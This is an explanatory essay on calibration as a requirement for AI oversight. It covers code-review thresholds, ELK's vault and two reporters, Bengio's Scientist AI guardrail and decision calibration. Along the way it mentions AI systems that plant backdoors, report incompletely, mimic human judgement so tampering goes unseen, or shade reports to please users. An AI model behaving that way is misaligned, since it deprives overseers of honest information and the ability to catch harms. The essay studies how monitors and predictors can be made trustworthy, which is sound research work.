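# Should AI oversight require calibrated beliefs or only calibrated decisions?

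## Calibration, decisions and what a model's belief could be

Calibration is a property of probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Meteorologists were checking forecasts this way by 1920. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from that year that compares 123 forecasts with the rain that followed. Machine-learning researchers have since applied the idea to the probabilities that AI systems attach to diagnoses, answers and proposed actions.

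People who oversee an AI system could require its probabilities to be right for any use, or require only that the decisions they base on those probabilities turn out, on average, as the probabilities would lead them to expect. A small example helps to distinguish the two requirements.

### A reviewer of code changes

Suppose an AI reviewer reads 1,000 proposed changes to a company's software and gives each one a probability of containing a serious flaw. An overseer then blocks or deploys each change. 100 of the changes are flawed, but nobody knows which ones at the time. The arithmetic is the same whether a flaw is a security hole that an engineer left by accident or a backdoor that a code-writing model put in on purpose.

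Companies already use similar reviewers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that checks every proposed change inside OpenAI. By October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. It leaves comments for engineers to act on, whereas the overseer in the example has only two options.

The reviewer is calibrated if, for every probability v it reports, a fraction v of the changes given that probability are flawed, so that P(flaw | report = v) = v. Suppose it reports only three probabilities. It gives 0.02 to 800 changes, of which 16 are flawed; 0.24 to 100 changes, of which 24 are flawed; and 0.60 to the last 100, of which 60 are flawed. These groups contain all 100 flawed changes, and in each group the reported probability equals the fraction that are flawed.

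No single change can show whether the reviewer is calibrated. A flaw in a change rated 0.02 is not by itself evidence of error, since 16 such flaws are expected. Even a group of 100 changes gives only a rough check. If each change rated 0.60 really had a 60% chance of a flaw, independently of the others, the group would often contain 55 or 65 flaws by luck alone. Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, which is zero here.

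Requiring calibrated probabilities also constrains groups of code changes rather than any single change, and the reviewer's own numbers define the groups. Calibrated predictions give the number of events that will occur without showing which ones (Höltgen 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*). Two calibrated forecasters can even disagree about the same case. One may put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% and another at 30%, because each number is an average over a different set of days (Gopalan and Hu 2025, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*). It is unclear whether a single case even has a true probability. A code change either has the flaw or doesn't, and outcomes alone cannot reveal whether the underlying process involves any chance (Dwork, Kim and colleagues 2020, *Outcome Indistinguishability*).

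### From a probability to a decision

To act on the reviewer's numbers, the overseer needs a loss function, which is a table or rule that scores how bad each action is under each outcome. The overseer can block or deploy a change that is either flawed or sound, so the table has four cells. Blocking a flawed change and deploying a sound one both have zero loss. Blocking a sound change is a false alarm, with loss F, and deploying a flawed change is a missed flaw, with loss M. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard form of the Bayes decision rule, which picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the stated probabilities.

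Let p be the stated probability of a flaw. Blocking costs F if the change is sound, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. Deploying costs M if the change is flawed, so its expected loss is pM. Blocking is the cheaper action when

(1 − p)F < pM, that is, when p > F / (F + M).

The threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed flaw. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the overseer blocks a change only when a flaw is more likely than not. If a missed flaw is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05, and the overseer blocks many changes that are probably fine.

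The derivation treats p as the real chance of a flaw, but the overseer has only a report of that chance. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) contains a proof that a person who sees only a calibrated score minimises expected loss by comparing it with this same threshold, as she would with the true conditional probability. When the costs change, she can move the threshold without changing the reviewer. Silva Filho and colleagues count this among the main practical reasons to want calibration, since with a poorly calibrated score she would have to search for the best threshold again each time.

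Real loss functions have more terms. Trębacz and colleagues want a proposed finding to reach an engineer only if the expected saving from a correct finding (S) exceeds the cost of checking it (V) plus the expected damage from a false alarm (F). The finding is worth showing when pS − V − (1 − p)F is positive, which gives a threshold of (V + F)/(S + F). If checking is free, this is the formula above with S in place of M. They gave up some detection to keep false alarms rare in the reviewer that people see, but thought over-sensitivity acceptable in automatic checks used while training a code-writing model. Both of the example's cost settings therefore have rough counterparts inside one company.

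Calibration also lets the overseer calculate her expected loss before any flaw comes to light. If false alarms and missed flaws are equally bad, she blocks the 100 changes rated 0.60 and expects 40 false alarms. She deploys the other 900 and expects 16 + 24 = 40 missed flaws. Counting each error as one unit of loss, she expects to lose 80 units, which matches her actual loss.

### Calibrated and uninformative

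A second reviewer that reports 0.10 for every change is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the changes are flawed, but its reports don't help distinguish flawed changes from sound ones. The table compares this reviewer with the first, again counting a false alarm as one unit of loss.

| Reviewer | Cost of a missed flaw | Threshold | Changes blocked | False alarms | Missed flaws | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
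| Three numbers | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Always 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Three numbers | 19 | 0.05 | 200 | 116 | 16 | 420 |
| Always 0.10 | 19 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 900 |

With the constant reviewer, the overseer either deploys everything or blocks everything, depending on whether her threshold is above or below 0.10. Her loss forecasts are still exact, at 100 and 900 units, but the result is worse.

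The constant reviewer lacks informativeness, which is how finely predictions separate cases with different chances. Statisticians have called it refinement or sharpness since the work of Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg in the early 1980s. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) retells their argument with a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain and can be both calibrated and useless. The Brier score measures calibration and refinement together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a flaw, 0 for none), so lower is better, and it splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The constant reviewer scores 0.090 and the three-number reviewer about 0.058. The calibration part is zero for both, so the whole difference comes from informativeness.

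The expected calibration error is zero for both reviewers, so it does not detect this difference. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the same criticism of the measure as it is now applied to language models. A reviewer with a low calibration error may report 0.10 throughout because it cannot tell the changes apart, or it may be able to tell them apart and report 0.10 anyway. Separating these cases requires knowing what the reviewer believes, which could mean at least three things for a language model.

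### Reported, revealed and decoded belief

Reported belief is the probability stated in a model's output. It is the easiest to collect, but researchers often use a different quantity in its place, the probability the model assigns to the words of a given answer when generating text. Findings differ on which is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) presents evidence that the ranking can reverse depending on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers are identical.

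Revealed belief is the probability a model's choices imply. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later Leonard Savage, showed how to reconstruct a person's degrees of belief from their preferences among bets. To apply this to an AI reviewer that must block or deploy a change, an overseer can present the same change in several separate conversations, varying how bad a missed flaw is compared with a false alarm. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses this method with missed events 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as false alarms. In the reviewer's case, blocking is then the better choice when the probability of a flaw is above 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%, respectively. A reviewer that blocks the change at ratios of 19 and 9 but deploys it at 4 and 2 is acting as if the chance of a flaw is between 10% and 20%.

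That inference assumes the model weighs the costs as instructed. If it in effect puts extra weight on missed flaws, it will block at lower probabilities, and the observer will infer a belief that is too high. Smolin and Wilder therefore estimate each prompt's actual threshold from the data. This requires something to fix the scale, and they use the model's stated probabilities. Their estimates of revealed beliefs thus depend partly on reported ones, which is hard to avoid when nobody knows the model's preferences independently.

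Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubted that the behavioural route would work. They were unsure whether language models have preferences, and one cannot pay a model for winning a bet. But researchers do have complete access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Decoded belief is the probability read from those activations, usually with a small trained classifier called a probe. In the code-review case, one would train the probe on past changes whose flaws are now known, then apply it to new ones.

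A probe will return a number whether or not the number deserves the name of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the decoded values are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: they roughly obey logic and the probability axioms, and survive rephrasing.
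- Uniformity: the same decoding works across subjects.
- Use: the model draws on the representation in producing its output.

Probes can fail these conditions. When the two philosophers added negated sentences to one set of common facts, the accuracy of an earlier team's probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The "use" condition matters especially for a code reviewer, because activations could carry traces of a flaw that don't affect anything the model does. A good probe may also owe part of its success to the outside information its trainers supplied in the labels.

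The three can differ in practice. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with a forecasting model's stated probabilities on 3,020 attempts at forecasting questions. The expected calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probabilities, and forecasts stated at 0.93 were correct only 70% of the time. A model may also lack a single internal confidence value. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations just before the answer predicted both a model's verbal confidence and a separately calibrated confidence score, but predicted each largely independently of the other.

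The code-review example shows how much a gap between the senses of belief can matter. Suppose the reviewer reports 0.10 for all 1,000 changes, which is perfectly calibrated. It then decides which changes to block, with wrong blocks and missed flaws weighted equally, and blocks 100, of which 60 turn out to be flawed. A reviewer acting on 0.10 would have blocked nothing. Although the reports are identical, 60% of the blocked changes are flawed, compared with about 4% of the rest. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn this pattern into a test. If a model's actions still help to predict the outcome once its stated probability is known, the statement has left out something the model acted on. They treat this as separate from calibration, since a decision maker can sincerely hold badly calibrated beliefs.

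So "calibrated beliefs" is ambiguous. In most studies of calibration it would mean reported belief. For a model that acts by itself, revealed belief is more relevant, and an overseer who suspects that reports are incomplete will care about decoded belief. One influential proposal is meant to make the distinction unnecessary. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) put forward a "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm and stop the action if the estimate crossed a threshold, much as the overseer does with code. The current version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), calls a predictor honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, meaning that its prior, model class and data determine its output and the effects of giving an answer have no influence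 on it. If training achieved that, the predictor would have no incentive to report anything but its best estimate, but this can't be taken for granted with ordinary language models.

### Three requirements

An overseer who requires calibrated beliefs wants a fraction v of the changes given probability v of being flawed to be flawed, for every v, so that the probabilities can later be used for any purpose. An overseer who requires only calibrated decisions first names her losses, such as those in the two settings above. She then wants the average loss computed from the predictions to equal the average loss actually suffered. Zhao and colleagues call this decision calibration. An overseer can also name a set of tests instead of losses, and require that none of them can distinguish the real record of flaws from one drawn at random from the reviewer's probabilities by more than a small margin.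 Dwork and colleagues call this outcome indistinguishability.

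## The case for requiring calibrated beliefs

If the code reviewer's probabilities are calibrated, the overseer can change how heavily she weighs each kind of error without changing the reviewer. A theorem shows that this advantage holds for every decision that she or anyone else might base on those probabilities.

### Taking a calibrated prediction at face value

Gopalan and Hu state the theorem for any decision task, meaning a set of actions and a payoff u(a, y) for taking action a when the outcome is y (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The best response to a prediction is the action with the highest expected payoff under that prediction, which is the Bayes decision rule's choice with payoffs in place of losses. If the predictor is perfectly calibrated, no rule for turning predictions into actions has a higher average payoff than best response. The threshold rule for blocking or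 deploying code is the special case with two actions.

The proof sorts the cases by their predictions. Someone who sees only the number v can't tell the cases in that group apart, so she has to choose one action for all of them. Calibration means that the event happens in a fraction v of the group, so the average payoff of action a there is

v · u(a, 1) + (1 − v) · u(a, 0).

This is exactly what the best response maximises. It is therefore the best choice in every group, and so the best overall.

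Suppose the code reviewer's overseer can now send a change to an engineer who catches every flaw. Each inspection adds half the loss of a false alarm, and a missed flaw is still 19 times as bad as a false alarm. For changes rated 0.24, the expected loss is 4.56 from deploying, 0.76 from blocking and 0.5 from inspecting, so she sends them to the engineer. She still deploys the changes rated 0.02 and blocks those rated 0.60. Her total loss falls from 420 units to 394 with the same reviewer.

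Conversely, if best response is optimal for every decision task, the predictor must be perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu prove this with a single task. The decision maker chooses a number a between 0 and 1 and receives 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her best response to the prediction v is to choose v. If the event happens in a fraction w of the cases where the prediction is v, she would have received (w − v)² more on average by choosing w, so any miscalibration makes best response suboptimal.

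Most decision makers are less sensitive than that. If the reviewer had rated the middle group 0.10 when 24% of its changes were flawed, an overseer with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.05 would have acted the same way as if she had known the true rate. But an overseer who thinks a missed flaw is five times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of about 0.17, so she would deploy all 100 changes and lose 120 units, when she would have lost only 76 by blocking them. With two actions, a wrong probability hurts only people whose thresholds lie between the stated number and the true one. Requiring calibration protects all of these people, even if their thresholds aren't known in advance.

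Predictions that are only approximately calibrated still limit how much an overseer can lose by trusting them. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average loss is at most twice the expected calibration error, so an error of 0.05 caps it at 0.10 per decision. This loss is measured only against rules that use just the prediction, so an overseer who also knows who wrote a change may do better by overruling the reviewer. The theorem is also about an event that either happens or doesn't, and calibrating a vector of probabilities over many outcomes can take a prohibitive number of samples.

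### When the system also makes the decision

If the AI system chooses the action instead of the overseer, its values matter as well as its beliefs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) models a principal who is unsure about an agent's beliefs, values and reach, which is the range of problems and options open to it.

Suppose first that the two have the same values and face the same problems. The principal will want to delegate every possible decision if and only if she "totally trusts" the agent, a result that Kevin Dorst and colleagues published in 2021. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t too:

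E[X | the agent's expectation of X ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t.

A calibrated code reviewer meets a version of this condition for flaws, because at least 60% of the changes it rates 0.60 or higher are flawed. Total trust requires the condition to hold for everything the agent has beliefs about.

In one of the paper's examples, better information doesn't make up for different values. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it and get nothing. If she always opens it, she expects to gain 2. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her expected gain to about 2.33. But Bob's own payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens it when leaving it would be better for Alice, and sometimes the reverse. Her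 expected gain if he decides is therefore about 1.92, less than if she always opens the box herself.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating every decision requires a much stricter condition. The agent must share any preference the principal would have between two actions if she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. Delegating a narrower set of decisions can work despite more disagreement, including bad calibration. In another of their examples, an agent gives a 0.6 chance of rain whenever rain is certain and a 0.4 chance whenever it is certain not to rain. The principal, who would otherwise say 0.5, should still let this agent decide whether to take a simple bet on rain, whatever the price.

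Although this example favours requiring only good decisions, the agent's miscalibration still wastes information. If a bet that pays 1 when it rains costs 0.90, the agent always declines, even when the principal would accept if she could see the agent's probability of 0.6 and knew what it meant. A calibrated agent with the same information would take the bet every time it was going to rain.

Few people would claim to have established near-perfect alignment in a powerful AI system. One response is to ask the system only for its beliefs and let something else choose what to do.

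### A predictor kept apart from the agent

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI takes this approach. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where he is scientific director, has adopted the design principle that a system can understand the world without preferring some outcomes over others. Scientist AI's predictor should approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed set of data.

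In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues put two main conditions on a predictor's training. First, the data must distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". A programmer's note that a patch is harmless would be entered as the programmer's claim, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the patch is harmless. Second, training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, a condition they call consequence-invariance. A reviewer rewarded for keeping engineers happy might learn to report few flaws.

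The predictor can then serve as a guardrail for another system. *AI Safety* (2026) gives a software patch as an example of what such a system might propose to deploy. The guardrail would work as follows:

1. The other system proposes to deploy the patch.
2. The predictor estimates the probability of a harmful event, which people have defined beforehand, if the patch goes out and if it doesn't.
3. The guardrail converts both probabilities p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtracts the second from the first.
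4. If the difference reaches a chosen threshold, the guardrail withholds the patch and a safe default takes over.

If deployment raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.01, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 withholds the patch. It would also withhold the patch if the probability rose from one in a million to one in 100,000, because the rule responds to relative increases. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious option. That assumption is false if attackers are already exploiting the hole that the patch closes. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to a separate analysis.

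This proposal needs calibrated beliefs because of step 2. People choose the harmful event and describe it in ordinary language, and the predictor must give a sound probability for whatever they describe. However, prediction isn't fully separate from naming harms, because training also has to give enough weight to questions relevant to safety.

### What the guarantees assume

A single average probability can hide a serious warning. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which, so that member may lose a vote. The committee can't underestimate the risk if it adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives.

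The paper ranks theories by posterior probability. A theory stays on the committee if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. For example, suppose three theories about a patch have posterior probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the chance of harm under each is 0.01, 0.10 and 0.60. The weighted average chance of harm is 0.062. With α = 0.10, the third theory drops out and the guardrail uses 0.10. With α = 0.04, it stays and the guardrail uses 0.60. If the guardrail blocks anything above 0.08, the patch would pass on the weighted average but is blocked at either value of α.

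The risk estimate that blocks the patch is deliberately too high, so it isn't calibrated. But the guarantee still depends on good beliefs, because the posterior determines which theories stay on the committee. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the committee, and the risk estimate never falls below the true risk. The true theory must therefore start with a nonzero prior probability. If that probability was one in a million and the overseer wants a 99% guarantee, α must be below one in 100 million. With α that small, theories that the evidence has almost ruled out could still block an action.

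The 2024 paper also tests the idea in a simulated game. An agent picks one of ten options in each of up to 25 rounds, and the game explodes if a reward goes above a limit. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare and rewards were low, and when α was close to 1, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed roughly like a guardrail that used the plain average. The agent began with equal belief in 1,024 theories, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001, but the estimates erred on the safe side much more often than the theorem guarantees.

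Perfect beliefs don't help much if the risk threshold for each action is set without accounting for how risks add up. Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds would be about 93%.

The 2026 paper deals with a different worry, that training might happen to produce a predictor that systematically hides a particular danger. It calls a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its use would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit over the whole deployment. The main theorem is

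P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The predictors that random initialization could produce before training can be grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 safety-critical turns each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors. The figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards the dangerous predictors.

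The theorem is short algebra, as the paper acknowledges, so the argument depends on C and R being small, and nobody can compute either in practice. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that it is small. The argument also covers only harms that need many errors or very large ones, so it doesn't cover a single backdoor that gets through because of one moderately wrong estimate. The posterior must also be good enough, which means that the data must contain the information needed to recognise the hazard, and a series of individually acceptable actions must not add up to an unacceptable risk.

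LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It still presents the Scientist AI as a monitor that would examine frontier systems' responses and history as well as their actions. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate aim is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. For now, however, the 2026 paper's bound applies only to a design. The paper sets out requirements for preparing the training data but no finished algorithm for doing so, and it stipulates that the predictor should not start from a pretrained language model.

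### The vault and the two reporters

The 2024 paper on guardrails also raises a problem about evidence. As long as the recording works, the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make the same predictions, so no amount of data from that period can favour the first over the second. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, had built a research programme around a similar gap, between what a model has worked out and what a human can see.

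"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good. Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture of it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form.

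The overseer would like to ask whether the diamond is still there. So the designers add a second component, a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. In the tampering case, it answers that the diamond is gone.
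- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. In the tampering case, it answers that the diamond is safe.

Their answers are identical on every training case, so the training loss is the same for both. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces them. An overseer who gets the human simulator learns only what she would have concluded anyway, and the search for good-looking plans again favours plans that fool the camera. She needs the predictor's information, including the part that no human could get from the same evidence.

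### Asking for informativeness as well

Calibration alone is too weak a requirement for eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose the 100 flaws in the earlier example of 1,000 code changes are backdoors that no human reviewer can see, but that the predictor's internal state distinguishes perfectly. The direct translator reports 1 for the 100 backdoored changes and 0 for the rest. The human simulator, if it models a reviewer who knows how common backdoors are, reports 0.10 for every change, like the constant reviewer. Both are calibrated, although only the direct translator identifies the backdoors.

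Its defenders can accept this and ask for informativeness too. If r is the reported probability and z the predictor's internal state, the stronger requirement is

P(flaw | r, z) = r,

which means that once the overseer has the report, the internal state has nothing more to tell her about the flaw. The direct translator meets this requirement. The human simulator doesn't, because knowing z would move the probability from 0.10 to 0 or 1.

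A reporter can vary its answers without being informative. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters for varied answers and describes how one could earn the reward by guessing. It could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and pick one of the situations a human would think possible. In the code example, it would call a random 10% of changes flawed. Its Brier score would be about 0.18, twice as bad as if it always reported 0.10, while the direct translator would get a perfect score of zero.

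The Scientist AI proposal already goes beyond calibration, since its target is the full posterior. But its accuracy condition, "epistemic caution", mainly rules out confidence that the posterior doesn't support. For example, a report below 0.05 fails if the posterior is above 0.10. Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor could pass this test while its hidden layers contain conclusions that its answers don't reveal. As a partial remedy, they add a second component that proposes explanations in plain language, and the predictor must assign probabilities to them. These probabilities feed into the final answer, so a false explanation should make the predictions worse. This remedy could still miss information that the model can't put into words.

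Informativeness is also hard to check where it matters most. If the overseer eventually learns which changes contained backdoors, she can compare the reviewer's Brier score with that of a constant 0.10 and see that the reviewer separates good changes from bad. Even then, she can't tell whether it reports everything in its internal state unless she can read that state. In the vault example, successful tampering leaves a false record that the diamond is safe, so the human simulator would get the better score.

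## The case for requiring only calibrated decisions

The overseer in the code-review example has two actions and a few ways of weighing errors. She can accept some wrong probabilities if they still lead her to good choices and she knows how much loss to expect from those choices. Zhao and colleagues designed decision calibration for users like her. In their main example, a company sells hospitals a model that predicts skin diseases from images. Each hospital has its own treatments and its own view of which errors are worst, and none of them saw how the company trained the model.

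### Simulated loss and true loss

Take a family of loss functions, L. Each loss has its own Bayes decision rule. A hospital can work out a rule's average loss in two ways. It can draw imaginary outcomes from the model's own predictions, which takes no knowledge of what happened to the patients, and compute the simulated loss. Or it can wait for the real outcomes and add up the true loss. A predictor p is decision calibrated for L if the two agree:

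E[ℓ(ŷ, δ(p(x)))] = E[ℓ(y, δ(p(x)))]

Here x is the case, y is the real outcome and ŷ is an outcome drawn from the prediction p(x). The equality must hold for every loss ℓ in L paired with the Bayes rule δ of any loss in L, so it also covers one hospital's losses under another hospital's decision rule. This is a special case of outcome indistinguishability in which the tests are decision makers.

The mixed pairs are included for the first guarantee, which Zhao and colleagues call no regret. Under this guarantee, a hospital can't do better by replacing its own rule with another from the family. The proof has three steps.

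1. The true loss of the hospital's own rule equals its simulated loss, by definition.
2. That simulated loss is no higher than the simulated loss of the borrowed rule, because the hospital's own rule is the best one if the predictions are true.
3. The simulated loss of the borrowed rule equals its true loss, by the definition again, this time for a mixed pair.

The second guarantee, accurate loss estimation, is step 1 by itself. It matters because hospitals often learn outcomes late or never. A software company has the same problem with backdoors, which can stay hidden for years. Once past cases have shown that a reviewer is decision calibrated, the overseer can estimate her losses on new changes before anyone knows which are flawed, provided the new changes resemble the old ones.

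A reviewer can pass this test with wrong probabilities. Suppose the overseer names two losses, with a missed flaw either equally bad as a false alarm or 19 times as bad. Her thresholds are then 0.5 and 0.05, which divide the possible reports into three bands. Decision calibration for these two losses requires that the average report in each band equal the fraction of flawed changes there. (The losses differ only in the price of a missed flaw, so errors among deployed and blocked changes can't cancel out under both.)

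The three-number reviewer gave 0.24 to 100 changes, of which 24 were flawed. Another version could give 0.10 to half of them and 0.38 to the other half, with 12 flawed changes in each half. Both numbers are wrong, but they average 0.24 and lie in the same band. The overseer makes the same decisions as before and still forecasts her losses of 80 and 420 units exactly. The wrong numbers would mislead someone with a threshold between 0.10 and 0.38, but she named no loss with such a threshold.

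### One scale for both requirements

Decision calibration gets stricter as the family of losses grows. A reviewer that distinguishes three outcomes might report a probability of 0.6 for a sound change, 0.3 for an accidental flaw and 0.1 for a planted backdoor. For predictions like this, Zhao and colleagues prove that three established kinds of calibration are each equivalent to decision calibration for a particular family of losses.

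| Kind of calibration | What has to be right | Equivalent family of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The probability of the likeliest outcome | Name an outcome or say "I don't know", with any cost of abstaining between 0 and the cost of an error |
| Classwise | The probability of each outcome, taken separately | Say yes, no or "I don't know" about one outcome, with any costs for the two errors |
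| Distribution | The whole vector of probabilities | Every loss function, with any number of actions |

Suppose the reviewer gives each of 100 changes a 0.6 probability of being sound, 0.3 of having an accidental flaw and 0.1 of containing a backdoor. In fact, 60 are sound, 10 have accidental flaws and 30 contain backdoors. The reports are confidence calibrated, because the most likely outcome has the right probability. An overseer who only decides whether to call a change sound or pass it to a human can safely use them. A security team deciding which changes to investigate would find three times as many backdoors as the reviewer predicted.

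Distribution calibration is the multi-outcome version of calibrated belief, so requiring calibrated beliefs is the same as requiring calibrated decisions for every possible loss function. The two camps disagree about how large the family of loss functions needs to be. Common practice falls well short of covering every loss function, since the usual checks on classifiers with many outcomes test confidence or classwise calibration.

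### How much data each requirement takes

The main argument for a smaller family is that nobody can check the largest one. To certify distribution calibration, an overseer needs enough cases for every vector of probabilities the model reports. If the model rounds each probability to the nearest 0.1, there are 11 possible vectors for two outcomes, 66 for three, 8,008 for seven and 92,378 for ten. With seven outcomes and 100 cases per vector, the overseer would need about 800,000 labelled cases. The number of vectors can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, and the data needed grows with it.

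Limiting the number of actions removes this problem. An action's expected loss is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so a loss with K actions cuts the space of vectors into at most K regions with flat boundaries, one region for each action. Two vectors in the same region lead to the same action, and only the average error across the region affects the loss. Zhao and colleagues show that a predictor is decision calibrated to within ε for all losses with K actions if and only if

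Σₐ ‖E[(ŷ − y) · 1(p(x) is in region a)]‖ ≤ ε

for every way of making such a cut. Flat cuts are simple enough that one sample of cases can check all of them together. With N cases and C outcomes, the error in the estimate is at most proportional to K^(3/2) · C/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. By this bound, doubling the number of outcomes calls for about four times as many cases.

For any single loss in the family, the overseer can recover distribution calibration by replacing each prediction with the average of all the predictions that lead to the same action. At a threshold of 0.05, the altered reviewer's predictions of 0.10, 0.38 and 0.60 all lead her to block. They average 0.42 over 200 changes, of which 84 are flawed. Replacing all three with 0.42 gives a reviewer that reports only 0.02 and 0.42, is perfectly calibrated and leads to the same decisions. At a threshold of 0.5, only 0.60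 leads her to block, so she would leave it unchanged and replace the other predictions with their average, about 0.044.

This gap between the two requirements doesn't arise for a single yes-or-no event. Each report is then a single number, and rounding the reports to 20 values leaves only 20 groups to check. Two-action losses also include every possible threshold, and a reviewer whose averages are right on both sides of every threshold is calibrated in the full sense. Giving up calibrated beliefs therefore saves an overseer little data unless she wants to know which of many kinds of flaw a change has, not just whether it is flawed.

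### Repairing a predictor

The same regions give a method for repairing a predictor that fails the test. It needs a set of cases with known outcomes.

1. Find the cut into K regions that shows the largest total error.
2. In each region, compute the average difference between the outcomes and the predictions.
3. Add that difference to every prediction in the region, adjusting the result if it is no longer a valid set of probabilities.
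4. Repeat until no cut shows an error above ε.

Suppose the code reviewer rates the middle group 0.10, although 24% of its changes are flawed, and correctly rates the other two groups 0.02 and 0.60. A first round might separate the 200 changes with the higher ratings. Of these, 42% are flawed but the ratings average 0.35, so the round would add 0.07 to each, making them 0.17 and 0.67. The next round would separate the top group and lower its rating from 0.67 to 0.60, while raising the other ratings by a little under 0.01.

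Every round lowers the squared error by at least ε²/K, so the procedure stops after at most about K/ε² rounds. Like calibrated beliefs, decision calibration doesn't guarantee informativeness, since a reviewer that always reports 0.10 is decision calibrated for every loss. But repairing an informative predictor this way won't make it useless, because the squared error never rises on the cases used for the repair. Searching all cuts exactly is hard, so in practice Zhao and colleagues blur the boundaries and search by gradient descent, which enforces a slightly stricter condition.

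They tested the method on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven categories, using a classifier that was about 90% accurate. They used about 15% of the images for the repair. They first used a loss function based on medical considerations, with two actions, treatment and no treatment. The true loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss before the repair, and the two almost matched afterward. They then drew 500 loss functions at random, each with three actions. The gap between predicted and true loss shrank within about five rounds, both on average and for the worst of the 500, and ended up smaller than with Dirichlet calibration, an older method that fits one correction to the whole vector. Accuracy rose by 0.40% and squared error fell by 0.010.

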